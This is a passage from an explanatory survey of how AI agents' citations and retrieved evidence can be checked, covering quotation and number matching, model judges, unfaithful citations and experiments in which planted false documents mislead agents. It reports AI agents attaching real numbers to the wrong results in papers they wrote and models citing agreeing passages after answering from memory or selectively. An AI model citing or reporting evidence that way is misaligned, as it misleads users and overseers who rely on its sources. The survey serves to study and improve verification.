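A program can match words or numbers to partly check whether a retrieved snippet supports a claim, but a model has to do the rest of the check. The table lists four methods, from the most mechanical to the most interpretive. In each example, an agent cites a local source about the mayor or the town's budget.

| Method | An error it can catch | An error it can miss |
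|---|---|---|
| Quotation match | The agent quotes "she has resigned", but the article does not contain those words | The full sentence reads, "A hoax post says she has resigned" |
| Number comparison | The agent reports a roads budget of $4.8 million, but no such figure appears in the council's table | The agent reports $4.3 million, which comes from the parks row |
| Entailment model | The article says the mayor "may resign", and the agent drops "may" | The article says she took office in 2019, and the agent writes 2016 |
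| Separate language model that sees only the claim and the passage | The agent treats "declined to comment" as a denial | The article has a correction further down, outside the passage |

### Matching quotations

A program checks a quotation by searching the source for the quoted words as a continuous string. Small formatting differences can make the search fail, so the system in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) first converts curly quotation marks to plain ones and removes extra spaces. It also rejects quotations shorter than two words or eight characters because they could match almost any text.

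*A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) ran this kind of test on 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals, and 90.1% matched the stored text. Some failures came from faults in the test. For example, the program added a backslash before every quotation mark in the source, so a quotation that contained a quotation mark could not match.

Lawyers often quote only the relevant parts of a provision, and a simple search would flag such a quotation as invented. *GRACE* (2026), a set of questions about Canadian law, therefore also accepts a quotation if each of its fragments appears in the act. But leaving out words between fragments can change the meaning. An agent could shorten "The mayor may not dismiss the council" to "The mayor may ... dismiss the council", and both fragments would pass.

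Even an unbroken quotation shows only where the words came from, so *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) scores quotation matches separately from correctness.

Khosravi and Huo measured how many errors get past such a check. In 240 of their tasks, an agent read a security advisory or a clinical trial's entry criteria and answered questions such as whether the trial admitted only adults. The program accepted an answer only if the agent had opened the text and quoted at least eight consecutive characters from it. It rejected 72 of 370 answers, all because the quotation did not match.

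Of the 298 answers the program accepted, 30 were wrong. The agent classified six trials as adults-only although their minimum age was under 18, and it attributed package names or version numbers to 11 advisories that did not contain them. These mistakes led to unsupported conclusions in 4.6% of the tasks.

Khosravi and Huo then added a second check, in which the same model reread the source in a new conversation without seeing the first answer or its quotation. The program accepted the answer only if the two answers agreed. This left 6 wrong answers among 222 and reduced unsupported conclusions to 0.8% of tasks.

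The second check refused 65 answers. Of these, 19 were wrong (76% of the wrong answers that reached it) and 46 were right (18% of the right ones). The average score for supported conclusions fell from 57.5 to 55.1 out of 100, and each task needed about 1.2 more model calls. The check caught all 12 wrong answers about clinical trials but only 7 of 13 about security advisories, where the model often repeated its mistake. A different model might catch more of these mistakes.

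### Comparing numbers

Numbers are easier to check than quotations if the source stores them in a structured form. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a method for statistical databases and similar sources. The database returns each value with an identifier, the country, the year and the unit. The language model has to attach the identifier whenever it writes the number. The program that displays the answer then uses the identifier to look up the original value and marks the number as verified if it matches.

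The designer decides whether a match requires exact equality or allows rounding, a change of scale such as thousands, or a small difference when the text includes "about". In Solatorio's demonstration, the database gave the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412% and the model wrote 5.69%. Under the exact-equality rule, the program displayed a warning.

Solatorio's rounding rule has the program round both the displayed number and the database's value before comparing them. If it allowed rounding to whole numbers, it would accept 6.4% as a match for 5.7%. It would be safer to round only the database's value and require the displayed number to equal the result.

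Solatorio proves that every number marked as verified matches a stored value under the chosen rule. The model cannot fake the mark by writing a tick, because the display program ignores such symbols. A number without an identifier stays unmarked. He does not report how often models attach the identifiers correctly.

The proof does not cover the words around the number. If the model writes that Thailand's economy grew by 5.7% but attaches the identifier for the Philippine figure, the number still passes. A reader could notice the mistake if the display shows the country and year from the database. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* automates part of the check on years. When an agent compares numbers, it must quote each one with its period, and code rejects the comparison unless all the periods match.

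### Entailment models and separate language models

An entailment model can recognise support that is worded differently from the claim, but it may miss small details. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced facts (mostly years) in retrieved passages with false values and asked each question again. One model kept its original answer in 35 cases, each time citing a passage that no longer contained the value it gave.

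An entailment model gave these 35 bad citations higher scores on average than citations whose passages agreed with the answer (0.33 compared with 0.21), when it should have scored them lower. It could not reliably tell the two groups apart, and three other entailment models did no better. Searching the cited passage for the number would have flagged all 35 bad citations and only about 3.5% of the others.

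This failure is better evidence that these entailment models handle numbers poorly than that the problem lies in how language models cite. The cited passages in this test disagreed with the answers, so a good support check should have detected the mismatch. Abbas and colleagues attribute the failure to citing, arguing that a model answering from memory chooses a passage that agrees with its answer, which may be true in ordinary use.

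A general-purpose language model can follow more detailed instructions, such as to check every part of a claim. It usually works best as a separate judge that sees only the claim and the passage, so that the writer's reasoning cannot influence it. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical claims, two people reviewed 70 of a judge's labels. Both agreed with all 30 of its "fully supported" labels. Most of their disagreements with the judge were over claims that it had labelled partly supported and they considered fully supported.

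Judges are less reliable when they have to say what is wrong with a citation. *GANDR* (2026) used four labels for citations in legal answers, and its judge chose the same label as law-trained annotators only 45.8% of the time. The judge and the annotators often agreed that a claim lacked enough support but disagreed about the reason. Most of these disagreements don't affect a gate that uses only a yes-or-no answer.

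Partial support causes many of the remaining errors. *AtomCite* (2026) checked page-level citations in long documents and caught 97.3% to 98.6% of the errors that two people had confirmed. Every error it missed was a claim that the page supported only in part. For example, a document might cite a page for the claim that the mayor resigned after losing a vote of confidence, when the page mentions only the resignation.

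One remedy is to make the judge address each weakness explicitly. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, the judge must confirm that it checked the context and that the quotations cover the whole claim. Code rejects the evidence if either confirmation is missing, but the judge can still give a false confirmation.

A more powerful judge may not help much. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight judges on 624 claims and citations and found no clear difference in how well they judged factual support. But six language models had supplied the labels counted as correct, so the test could not detect mistakes that the judges shared with those models.

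### Combining exact and interpretive checks

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) combines these methods in a system called Sauron, which grades an agent's work against a list of criteria. For example, an agent might say it has updated a spending report, and one criterion might be that the report's total for Amazon matches the user's account. An investigating model finds $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data, and submits each figure with its location.

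A program then fetches the content at each location. It compares exact values itself and sends claims that need interpretation to a separate model, which sees only the claim and the fetched content. If the program cannot retrieve anything from the stated location, it rejects the claim. Sauron accepts the investigator's verdict only if the verified claims support it.

Sauron scored an F1 of 0.96 on 2,586 criteria that people had labelled, compared with 0.92 for the strongest rival. F1 accounts for both missed failures and false alarms. The researchers also built 637 pairs of agent runs, each with one faulty run and one clean run. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. All these runs came from one agent doing personal-assistant tasks.

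Access to evidence mattered more than the separate model's check. On a smaller set of 860 criteria, removing that model lowered F1 by 0.03, while removing access to the log of the agent's actions lowered it by 0.15. When Sauron's verdicts differed from people's, the difference was nearly always over what a criterion meant rather than what the evidence showed.

Sauron can check many more kinds of claim than Solatorio's method, but it has no comparable guarantee because it relies on models' judgements. It also marks a criterion as failed if it runs out of time before finding enough evidence.

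### Misattributed numbers in papers by AI agents

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) investigated how often a real number is attached to the wrong result. They used a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote papers on fifteen open research problems and left all their files behind. Annotators examined 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. For each number, they saw the surrounding text and the three best matches from the agent's files, but not the automatic checker's verdict.

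The annotators set aside 45 numbers that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, they traced 158 to the right result and 47 to the wrong one, and could not find the remaining 6. After adjusting for their sampling method, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong place. One paper reported an error of 0.045 that was a standard deviation from a different experiment. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, which appeared in the agent's files only as a time in seconds. A missing number is not necessarily invented, because the agent may have calculated it without saving it.

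A check that only searched for the number anywhere in the files accepted 87% of unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in another. The researchers' checker also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the results file. For example, a sentence about "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits matches an entry named "half_chain_entropy_bits". The checker then repeats the search with ten nearby values, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751, and certifies the original number only if it scores higher than all ten.

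They also gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the same evidence the annotators had seen. The table compares the methods on 129 numbers not used to tune them. Precision is the share of accepted numbers that were traceable, and recall is the share of traceable numbers that the method accepted.

| Method | Accepted | Of those, traceable | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere | 127 | 94 | 74% | 100% |
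| Strict checker | 57 | 51 | 89% | 54% |
| Language model | 102 | 91 | 89% | 97% |
| Checker and model both accept | 52 | 51 | 98% | 54% |

The strict checker did slightly better across all the labelled numbers, where 78 of the 85 it certified were traceable. On papers set aside for the final test, 27 of the 29 it certified were traceable. Its recall in normal use would be about a third, lower than the table suggests, because the sample was chosen to include many numbers it had certified.

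The language model found almost every traceable number but accepted 19 of the 47 numbers from the wrong source. The strict checker accepted 7 unsupported numbers in total. Combining the two methods works well because they tend to make different mistakes. The checker requires the same words, while the model can recognise a paraphrase but may accept a value that merely looks plausible. The methods are not fully independent, because the model received only the matches that the checker's search had found.

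Recall fell from 54% to 21% when a general measure of similarity in meaning replaced word matching. File labels often differ by a single abbreviation, such as the one for "standard deviation", and that difference can determine whether a number is correct.

### When a check finds no support

Most of the numbers that the strict checker did not certify were traceable. On the papers set aside for the final test, annotators traced 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers, or 57% after adjusting for sampling. The adjusted figure in the earlier sample was 72%. The checker often missed traceable numbers because a sentence contained several numbers, which weakened the match, or because an unrelated line in a log scored higher.

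The adjusted figures from the final test imply that the odds of a number being traceable rise by a factor of about 10 when the checker certifies it and fall by a factor of only about 1.4 when it does not. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore recommend sending uncertified numbers to a person for review. The language model can help decide which to review first, because 80% of the uncertified numbers it called traceable were in fact traceable.

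The same imbalance occurs in checks of ordinary text. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined labels from VeriScore, which compares claims with web search results. Human annotators confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. An "unsupported" label, like a "refuted" verdict that rests on a failed search, should not count as a contradiction.

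### Citations added after the answer

A citation can pass every test of support and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish citation correctness, which means that the cited passage supports the statement, from citation faithfulness, which means that the model relied on the passage. If a model answers from memory and then cites a passage that agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

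An earlier test planted words from a model's answer in a passage the model had not cited. If the model then cites that passage, its citation has followed the wording and may be weak evidence of where the answer came from. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with better controls on a model of 7 billion parameters. The model answered questions from five passages, with one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from a sentence into a passage that the model had not cited for it, and asked the question again.

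In one case, the model's answer was that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead, although the article about Ledger was still available. Those four words would also pass a quotation check.

The citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Without the planted words, the model did not cite that passage for the sentence. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers showed no clear improvement, and one was about 3 percentage points worse on the web-based set. The test could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points, so it does not rule out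 a small benefit.

The raw figures can be very misleading without the control. In another version, the researchers planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage every time without the planted words, and in 79% to 90% of cases with them. The second figure alone would look like strong evidence of unfaithful citation.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another explanation for their main result. The altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The test shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not which passage influenced the answer.

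van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B, an open model of 8 billion parameters. They ran it with relevant and irrelevant documents and copied internal values from one run to the other to find out which ones affected its decision to cite. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. The model's internal representation of the answer itself was not among the main influences. This suggests that the model may decide whether to cite partly separately from working out the answer, though the experiment covered only one model and mostly short factual questions.

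A passage-removal test removes the cited passage and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. The probability should fall if the model depended on the passage, but it may barely change if another passage contains the same fact or the model remembers it. Abbas and colleagues tested whether scores based on removing one passage could distinguish answers from the passages from answers from memory. Given a random answer of each kind, the scores ranked the two correctly only 54% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

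Replacing a fact with a false value gives a clearer result. If a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 and researchers change the year to 1958, a model that answers "1958" has used the passage, while one that answers "1932" has probably relied on memory. Researchers tested six open models of up to about 15 billion parameters and found that 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory. The rate generally rose with size among the five models from one family, but the researchers did not test larger models.

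These rates depend on how the researchers change the fact. One model's rate was 4.6% when they shifted dates by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they shifted them by 120 to 200 years, probably because the model was more likely to reject an implausible date. An earlier version of the test left the true values in passage titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

The four larger models cited a source for 89% to 100% of the answers that came from memory, about as often as for other answers, so the presence of a citation did not show which answers came from memory. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest model reported the passage's value, gave the value it remembered and said that the source appeared to be wrong. A receiving agent can then see that there is a disagreement to investigate.

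### Whether unfaithful citations matter to the receiver

An agent that receives a correct citation has a good reason not to care whether the sender read the passage before or after answering. The passage supports the claim equally well either way, and the agent can open it. A doctor who already knows the right dose of a drug might also look up a reference afterwards. In Alqithami's default design, the gate updates the stored belief from the record, so the sender's private reasons do not affect the size of the update.

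A sender who already has an answer can search for a passage that agrees with it and leave out the rest. Suppose a search returns five passages, each of which independently supports a true claim 90% of the time and a false claim 10% of the time. Support from a passage chosen at random has a likelihood ratio of 9. But if the sender cites any passage that agrees with the claim, it will find one for 41% of false claims and almost all true ones. The ratio then falls to about 2.4, even though the cited passage does support the claim.

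A sender can faithfully cite the passage it relied on while ignoring four others, so the receiver needs to see the other search results or run its own search.

Faithfulness is more useful for predicting whether the sender will be right next time. Suppose a model names a town's mayor from its training data and cites correct pages about her. After the town elects someone else, the model may keep giving the old name and attach whichever page looks closest. A receiver that checks every citation can catch this, but one that trusts the sender after checking a few earlier citations may not.

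Whether the sender took its answer from the passage or from memory also affects how much weight its own opinion deserves. An answer taken from the passage is not independent evidence, and a sender that answered from memory may have learned the fact from the same article during training.

van Dort and Heuss are more concerned about people who cannot judge the documents for themselves and may trust an answer because it has citations. An agent that passes on an answer without checking its sources leaves its user in that position.

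Receivers currently cannot reliably identify unfaithful citations. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, at most 45% of the citations that their best detector flagged were unfaithful, and the detector needed the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. An agent will usually gain more from checking whether the source supports the claim and looking at the search results that the sender left out than from trying to detect unfaithful citations.

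## Experiments on how models weigh retrieved evidence

Most agents have no gate, so if a retrieved passage contradicts what the language model learned in training, the model settles the conflict itself. Researchers study this by asking a model a question, asking it again with a document that gives a different answer, and checking which of the two answers the model then gives.

In 2021, Longpre and others swapped facts in passages and found that models mostly kept the answers they had learned in training. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) found that models could either accept or reject text that contradicted what they had learned, depending on how the researchers presented it. *ClashEval* (2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions. When only the model's own answer was right, a wrong document overrode it in 31% of cases for Claude Opus and 63% for GPT-3.5. When only the document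 was right, the models used it 79% to 90% of the time. They were less likely to accept a document if they had been confident in their own answer or if the document's value was implausible. For example, GPT-4o accepted 45 mg as a drug's maximum daily dose but rejected 300 mg. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) found that a text's similarity to the question predicted how persuasive it was to most models, while its readability did not. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) found that texts were more persuasive if they mentioned the person or thing the question was about.

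Newer models still often defer to false documents. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, selected questions on psychology, economics and health that five recent models could all answer reliably. They had a language model write documents supporting a plausible wrong answer to each question. The five models usually adopted the document's answer, and only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. The models resisted better on an older test whose false claims were easier to recognise.

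Responses that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer. A model that is surer of its answer may do both, so this doesn't prove that mentioning the conflict helps. Gemini and the two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer, so an agent or user who saw only the answer would not have known about it.

Some of this deference comes from following instructions. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), eight models told to answer only from a false document did so 95% to 99% of the time. Many retrieval systems give similar instructions.

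### When tools help and when they do harm

*When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how far an outside signal moves a model's belief. The formula uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, where 0 means 50% and positive values mean more likely than not.

ρ − η = λ(ν − η)

Here η is the model's log-odds for the right answer before it uses a tool, ν is the log-odds indicated by the tool's output, and ρ is the resulting log-odds. The weight λ ranges from 0, where the model ignores the output, to 1, where the output entirely replaces the model's earlier belief.

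Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, which is a log-odds of 2.20, and a misleading search result implies a probability of only 20%, or −1.39. If the model averages the two log-odds with a weight of 0.5 on the search result, the new log-odds are 0.41 and the probability falls to 60%. With a weight of 0.8, the log-odds are −0.67, the probability falls to 34%, and the model will probably change its answer.

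The formula takes a weighted average, whereas Bayes' rule adds the evidence to the existing belief. If the search result had pointed to 60%, a weight of 0.5 would have lowered the belief from 90% to 79%, even though the result favoured the same answer. Under Bayes' rule, an independent record with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would have raised it to 93%. The formula therefore suits a model that reconsiders the whole question after using a tool better than it suits an agent that combines separate records.

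Zhao and colleagues prove that the best weight to give the tool is zero if the model's log-odds for the right answer are at least as high as those the tool would produce on average. If they are lower, a small positive weight reduces the expected error. An agent can't apply this rule directly because it doesn't know which answer is right. A model that is 95% sure of a wrong answer should give the tool some weight, but it looks just as confident as one that is 95% sure of the right answer.

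The researchers tested three open models of up to about 30 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions, with Python and a Wikipedia search as tools. They measured the probability each model gave to each option before and after tool use. For the main model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, tool use raised the probability of the right answer by 17 percentage points on average. But when the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 80% before tool use, that probability fell by 15.5 points on average afterward, and 15.9% of these cases ended in a wrong answer.

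Some of this decline would happen by chance, because a high probability has more room to fall than to rise. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the observed changes among questions of similar difficulty. In the shuffled data, the probability of the right answer dropped from above 50% to below it in 10.3% of the high-confidence cases, compared with 16.3% in the real data. Tools therefore did harm strong correct beliefs, but the raw figures overstate the effect.

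They also used their theorem to divide the cases by whether the model's belief was stronger than the estimated support from the tool. Harmful changes occurred in 15.2% of cases where it was stronger and in 0.5% of the others. This comparison exaggerates the effect for two reasons. They estimated the tool's support from what happened in similar cases, so the first group consists of cases where tools tended to lower the probability. The second group also includes answers that were already wrong, which could not change from right to wrong.

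A model can switch from a right answer to a wrong one even after a tool returns correct output. One question asked how many ways there are to choose 82 items from 85. Qwen3-Coder-30B was 99% confident in the right option, which stated that both 98,770 and the formula C(85,3) were correct. Python confirmed that the two were equal. The model then switched, again with 99% confidence, to an option that gave only the number, on the grounds that it was more direct.

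Too much trust in tools does not explain all the errors. Of 5,725 wrong answers that followed tool use, about a third went against what the tool's output appeared to show. A model that deferred to the tool would not have given those answers, so misreading probably played a large part. GPT-5 labelled these cases, and its labels matched people's on 72 of the 100 that people checked.

Wording also affected how much weight the models gave to a false claim. The researchers took misleading clues from cases where a tool had done harm and gave them to the models again, with the tools turned off. The clue stayed the same but its introduction varied:

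| How the prompt introduced the clue | Right answers lost, average of three models |
|---|---|
| Something the model's earlier reasoning may have missed | 69.2% |
| A report from an external tool | 49.8% |
| Reference information | 44.1% |
| A report from an external tool, with a warning that tools can be wrong | 19.1% |

These rates are high because the clues had already misled a model once. Without a clue, the main model changed only 2% to 10% of its answers. The warning gave the lowest rate for all three models, but the other rows varied by model. One model was twice as likely to accept a clue presented as "reference information" as one presented as a tool report, and another was half as likely. All the clues were false, so the test does not show whether the warning would also make models reject correct information.

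Zhao and colleagues suggest having the model answer each question once with tools and once without. If the answers differ, their program chooses the one with the more concentrated probabilities. This raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.8 points over choosing at random between the two.

### One false summary among true records

Research agents can look for more evidence when something seems wrong, which a model with a single fixed document can't do. *DRNoise* (2026) tests whether they do when a false document offers an easy answer. Each of its 100 tasks has a correct answer that no single document states. One task asks which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent has to combine supplier codes, certificate dates and delivery times, and two separate sets of records lead to the same answer.

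The researchers ran each task twice. The second time, their only change was to add an ordinary-looking document that named the wrong supplier.

| Model | Right without the false document | Right with it | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
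| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The last column covers only tasks the model had solved without the false document, so the models could find those answers. Qwen3-32B solved too few tasks for its smaller drop to count as resistance. GPT-5.4's accuracy also fell in a different agent program, from 70% to 22%.

GPT-5.4 found at least one true record in every run, but it stopped searching sooner when the false document was present. It averaged 4.5 searches, down from 7.1, and found a complete set of records in 16% of runs, down from 45%.

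Even a modest tendency to stop early can cause many errors. In a simple version of the researchers' mathematical model, an agent needs m more searches to refute the false document. Before each search, there is a probability s that it stops and accepts the false answer. Its overall chance of error is then

1 − (1 − s)^m

If s is 20% and the agent needs five searches, it will be wrong 67% of the time. Allowing more searches does not help an agent that has already stopped.

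Besides stopping early, models could fail to act on evidence they had already found. In one run, GPT-5.4 read a record showing that a shipment due at 11:30 had arrived at 12:06, which ruled out the supplier in the false document. The record appeared again two searches later, and the model still chose that supplier.

The researchers also attributed the same false value to different sources. GPT-5.4 adopted it on 54% of the tasks it had previously solved when the source was an anonymous forum post, 84% when it was a trade publication, and 83% when it was an official audit report. The forum post also worded the claim more cautiously, which may have contributed to the lower rate. A careful reader would usually trust an official audit more than a trade publication, but GPT-5.4 adopted the value from both at almost the same rate.

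Telling GPT-5.4 to verify its answers helped, but specific instructions helped much more than general ones. When the researchers told it to check that its documents supported the answer and to "keep searching to confirm rather than stopping at the first plausible answer", correct answers rose from 12 to 28 out of 100. When they warned it that some documents might be summaries that state an answer directly, and told it to check those against individual records, correct answers rose to 67. Requiring at least two supporting records gave a similar result, 64.

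The specific instructions tell the model what form the false document will take, which a designer usually won't know. Still, the results with them show that GPT-5.4 was already able to do much better. When the researchers gave it all the records at once, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly despite the false document. A designer could therefore have a program collect the underlying records before the model answers.

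### Information about the source

The name of a source affects which claims models favour. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's date of birth. The people, places and sources were fictional, so the models could not rely on memory. Most models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users.

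The models often reversed these preferences when a less credible source's version appeared more than once, although repeating a claim adds no evidence. Further training reduced this effect by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

A model's answers about which sources are credible don't reliably predict which sources it will favour. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models named one kind of source as more credible but favoured the other when the two disagreed. Which source a model rates as more credible also depends on the subject. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), people found vague New Age statements more credible from a scientist than from a spiritual leader, while most models did the opposite.

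These models had only a name or a job title to go on. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, gave models background on real news outlets, mainly from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates them. They collected 611 claims for which Google's top ten results included both supporting and opposing pages, according to GPT-4. They then used the background at different stages. The table gives macro-F1 scores for two of their three models when the models answered directly:

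| Use of outlet background | Llama-3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Remove pages from low-rated outlets | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Rank passages partly by outlet rating | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Show the background beside each passage | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Showing the model the background helped slightly. Ranking passages by rating made the results worse, probably because it favoured passages that came from reputable outlets but contained little about the claim. Removing low-rated outlets can also remove the misleading report that a correction refers to, which makes the correction harder to understand.

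Macro-F1 is more informative than accuracy here because 486 of the 611 claims were false. A program that called every claim false would be right 79.5% of the time, and the most accurate system in the study reached only 80.7%. Background also made little difference to four researchers who checked a small sample of claims. They were right 49.5% of the time without it and 50.3% with it.

An outlet's reputation is an average over many stories, but an agent has to judge a particular story. Suppose a newspaper prints 1,000 stories and 20 are wrong. Other outlets dispute 50 of its stories, including 15 of the wrong ones. The newspaper is right 98% of the time overall but only 70% of the time when another outlet disagrees. An agent resolving a conflict is judging one of the disputed stories, so the 98% figure would make it too confident.

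Ratings also miss many errors. Media Bias/Fact Check had marked only about 30% of the misleading sources in the study as unreliable. Some of the others may have been unrated, but a well-rated outlet can also repeat a false report.

An outlet's source for a claim is often more useful than the outlet's rating. One claim in the study was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron. Mehr News Agency repeated reports that he had quit, while the BBC reported that Pogba called those reports fake. The BBC has the better reputation, but the stronger reason to believe its article is that it quotes Pogba, who would know whether he had quit. If Mehr had carried the same quotation, its low rating would have mattered much less, provided the agent could confirm that the quotation was genuine.

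### When supporting evidence is withdrawn

If a source withdraws a report, an agent should remove that report's effect on its belief but keep the effect of everything else. Suppose two newspapers independently report that the mayor resigned, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 9. Starting from 50%, the reports raise the agent's belief to about 99%. If one newspaper withdraws its report without saying that the mayor stayed, the belief should fall to 90%, and the agent should still answer that she resigned. If the newspaper instead prints a correction saying that she did not resign, the agent has new evidence against the claim.

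*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested whether models make this distinction. In its simplest task, a model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. The researchers then withdraw B's priority, but B is still the right choice because B has the highest score. In other versions, another candidate has the highest score, so withdrawing B's priority should change the answer.

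They tested ten open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on this task and three others that required tracking events or making logical inferences. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with brief reasoning | Should change, with brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
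| Tracking events (bAbI) | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| Logic (ProofWriter) | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

In the first task, every model knew the right answer at the start, yet on average they abandoned it more than half the time when they should have kept it. A test with only cases where the answer should change would have missed this problem, and the models would have scored highly. The same pattern appeared in the two logic tasks but not in the event-tracking task. Models also differed widely. In the first task, Llama-3.1-8B kept 91.1% of the answers that should have stayed the same, while Qwen3-14B kept only 17.1%.

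Some models apparently misread the withdrawal of B's priority to mean that B was no longer eligible. The mistake is understandable, since people often mention that a reason no longer holds when they expect the decision to change. A clearer notice, such as "this report is withdrawn, but other evidence still counts", might prevent some of these errors.

A general instruction to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy in five of the models by an average of only 3.2 points when the answer should stay the same. Training on examples of each task raised it by 31.5 to 53.2 points. But models trained only on choosing a candidate improved by just 2 to 6 points on the other tasks, so they may have learned that task more than how to handle withdrawn evidence in general.

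An agent can avoid relying on this skill by storing each record separately and recalculating its belief when a source withdraws one. Alqithami's method, which recalculates from the full set of records, could be adapted to do this.

### When the document is always wrong

In the tests by Luo and colleagues and in *DRNoise*, the added document is always wrong, so a model could get a perfect score by always ignoring it. On the web, a page that directly answers a question is often right, so an agent that always rebuilt the answer from original records would waste much of its time.

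Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, tested the same questions with right information and with wrong information. They scored each method by its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. With one Qwen model, methods that followed the supplied information scored 64 to 72 when it was right and −57 to −74 when it was wrong. Answering from memory alone, the model scored about −1. A method that scored 70 and −70 would be better than memory if at least half the documents were right, and worse if most were wrong.

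A fixed rule, such as always trusting the document, can provably be the best choice for one mix of documents and a poor choice for another. How strongly the document disagrees with the model is also not enough to decide which to trust. With a Llama model and wrong documents, a standard measure of disagreement averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was not.

Two things did help: having the model state what it knew about the facts in the document before answering, and telling the system what share of the documents were right. The first raised the Qwen model's accuracy with wrong documents from 8% to 67% on questions it could answer from memory. With the true share, the full system outscored the best existing method by up to 26 points. An agent on the web would have to estimate that share, and the estimate might be badly wrong for a new topic.

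Artificial documents also leave out many of the clues that real ones provide. Fictional newspapers have no past record, and the false summaries in *DRNoise* have no author to contact or correction to find. Real documents can be harder to judge, though, because several may share a source or be partly right. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) includes a more natural test, where conflicts arise as an agent searches and uses tools. Researchers still need to know the right answer to score the test, so disputed questions and recent events are hard to include.

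Most of these studies also count how often answers change, so they miss any drop in belief that leaves the answer the same. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) instead measures the change in log-odds after each piece of evidence from earlier scientific studies. Researchers could use the same measure to test whether a model gives an audit report more weight than a forum post even when neither changes its answer.

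## Experiments with gates that admit only checked evidence

A gate weighs evidence in place of the language model, so its decisions are only as good as its rules and the labels on its records. Alqithami tested his belief revision contracts on simulated agents with mislabelled records, on quiz questions with no evidence, and on scientific claims with retrieved passages.

### Simulated agents with mislabelled records

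The simulation used no language model. In each of 400 trials, a program linked 25 agents in a random network and chose one of two answers as the truth. It set the starting beliefs so that only about a quarter of the agents favoured the right answer. Five agents also received one record each. Every record's source was right, but the record's label had a fixed chance of pointing to the wrong answer. Over eight rounds, agents passed all their records to their neighbours, and in 399 of the trials every agent ended up with all five.

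The gate let an agent update only if enough of its records pointed to the same answer and they outnumbered the rest. Each record then changed the odds by a factor of 4, and the fallback was the same as in the worked contract. The table gives the share of agents with the right answer after eight rounds, with a 20% error rate:

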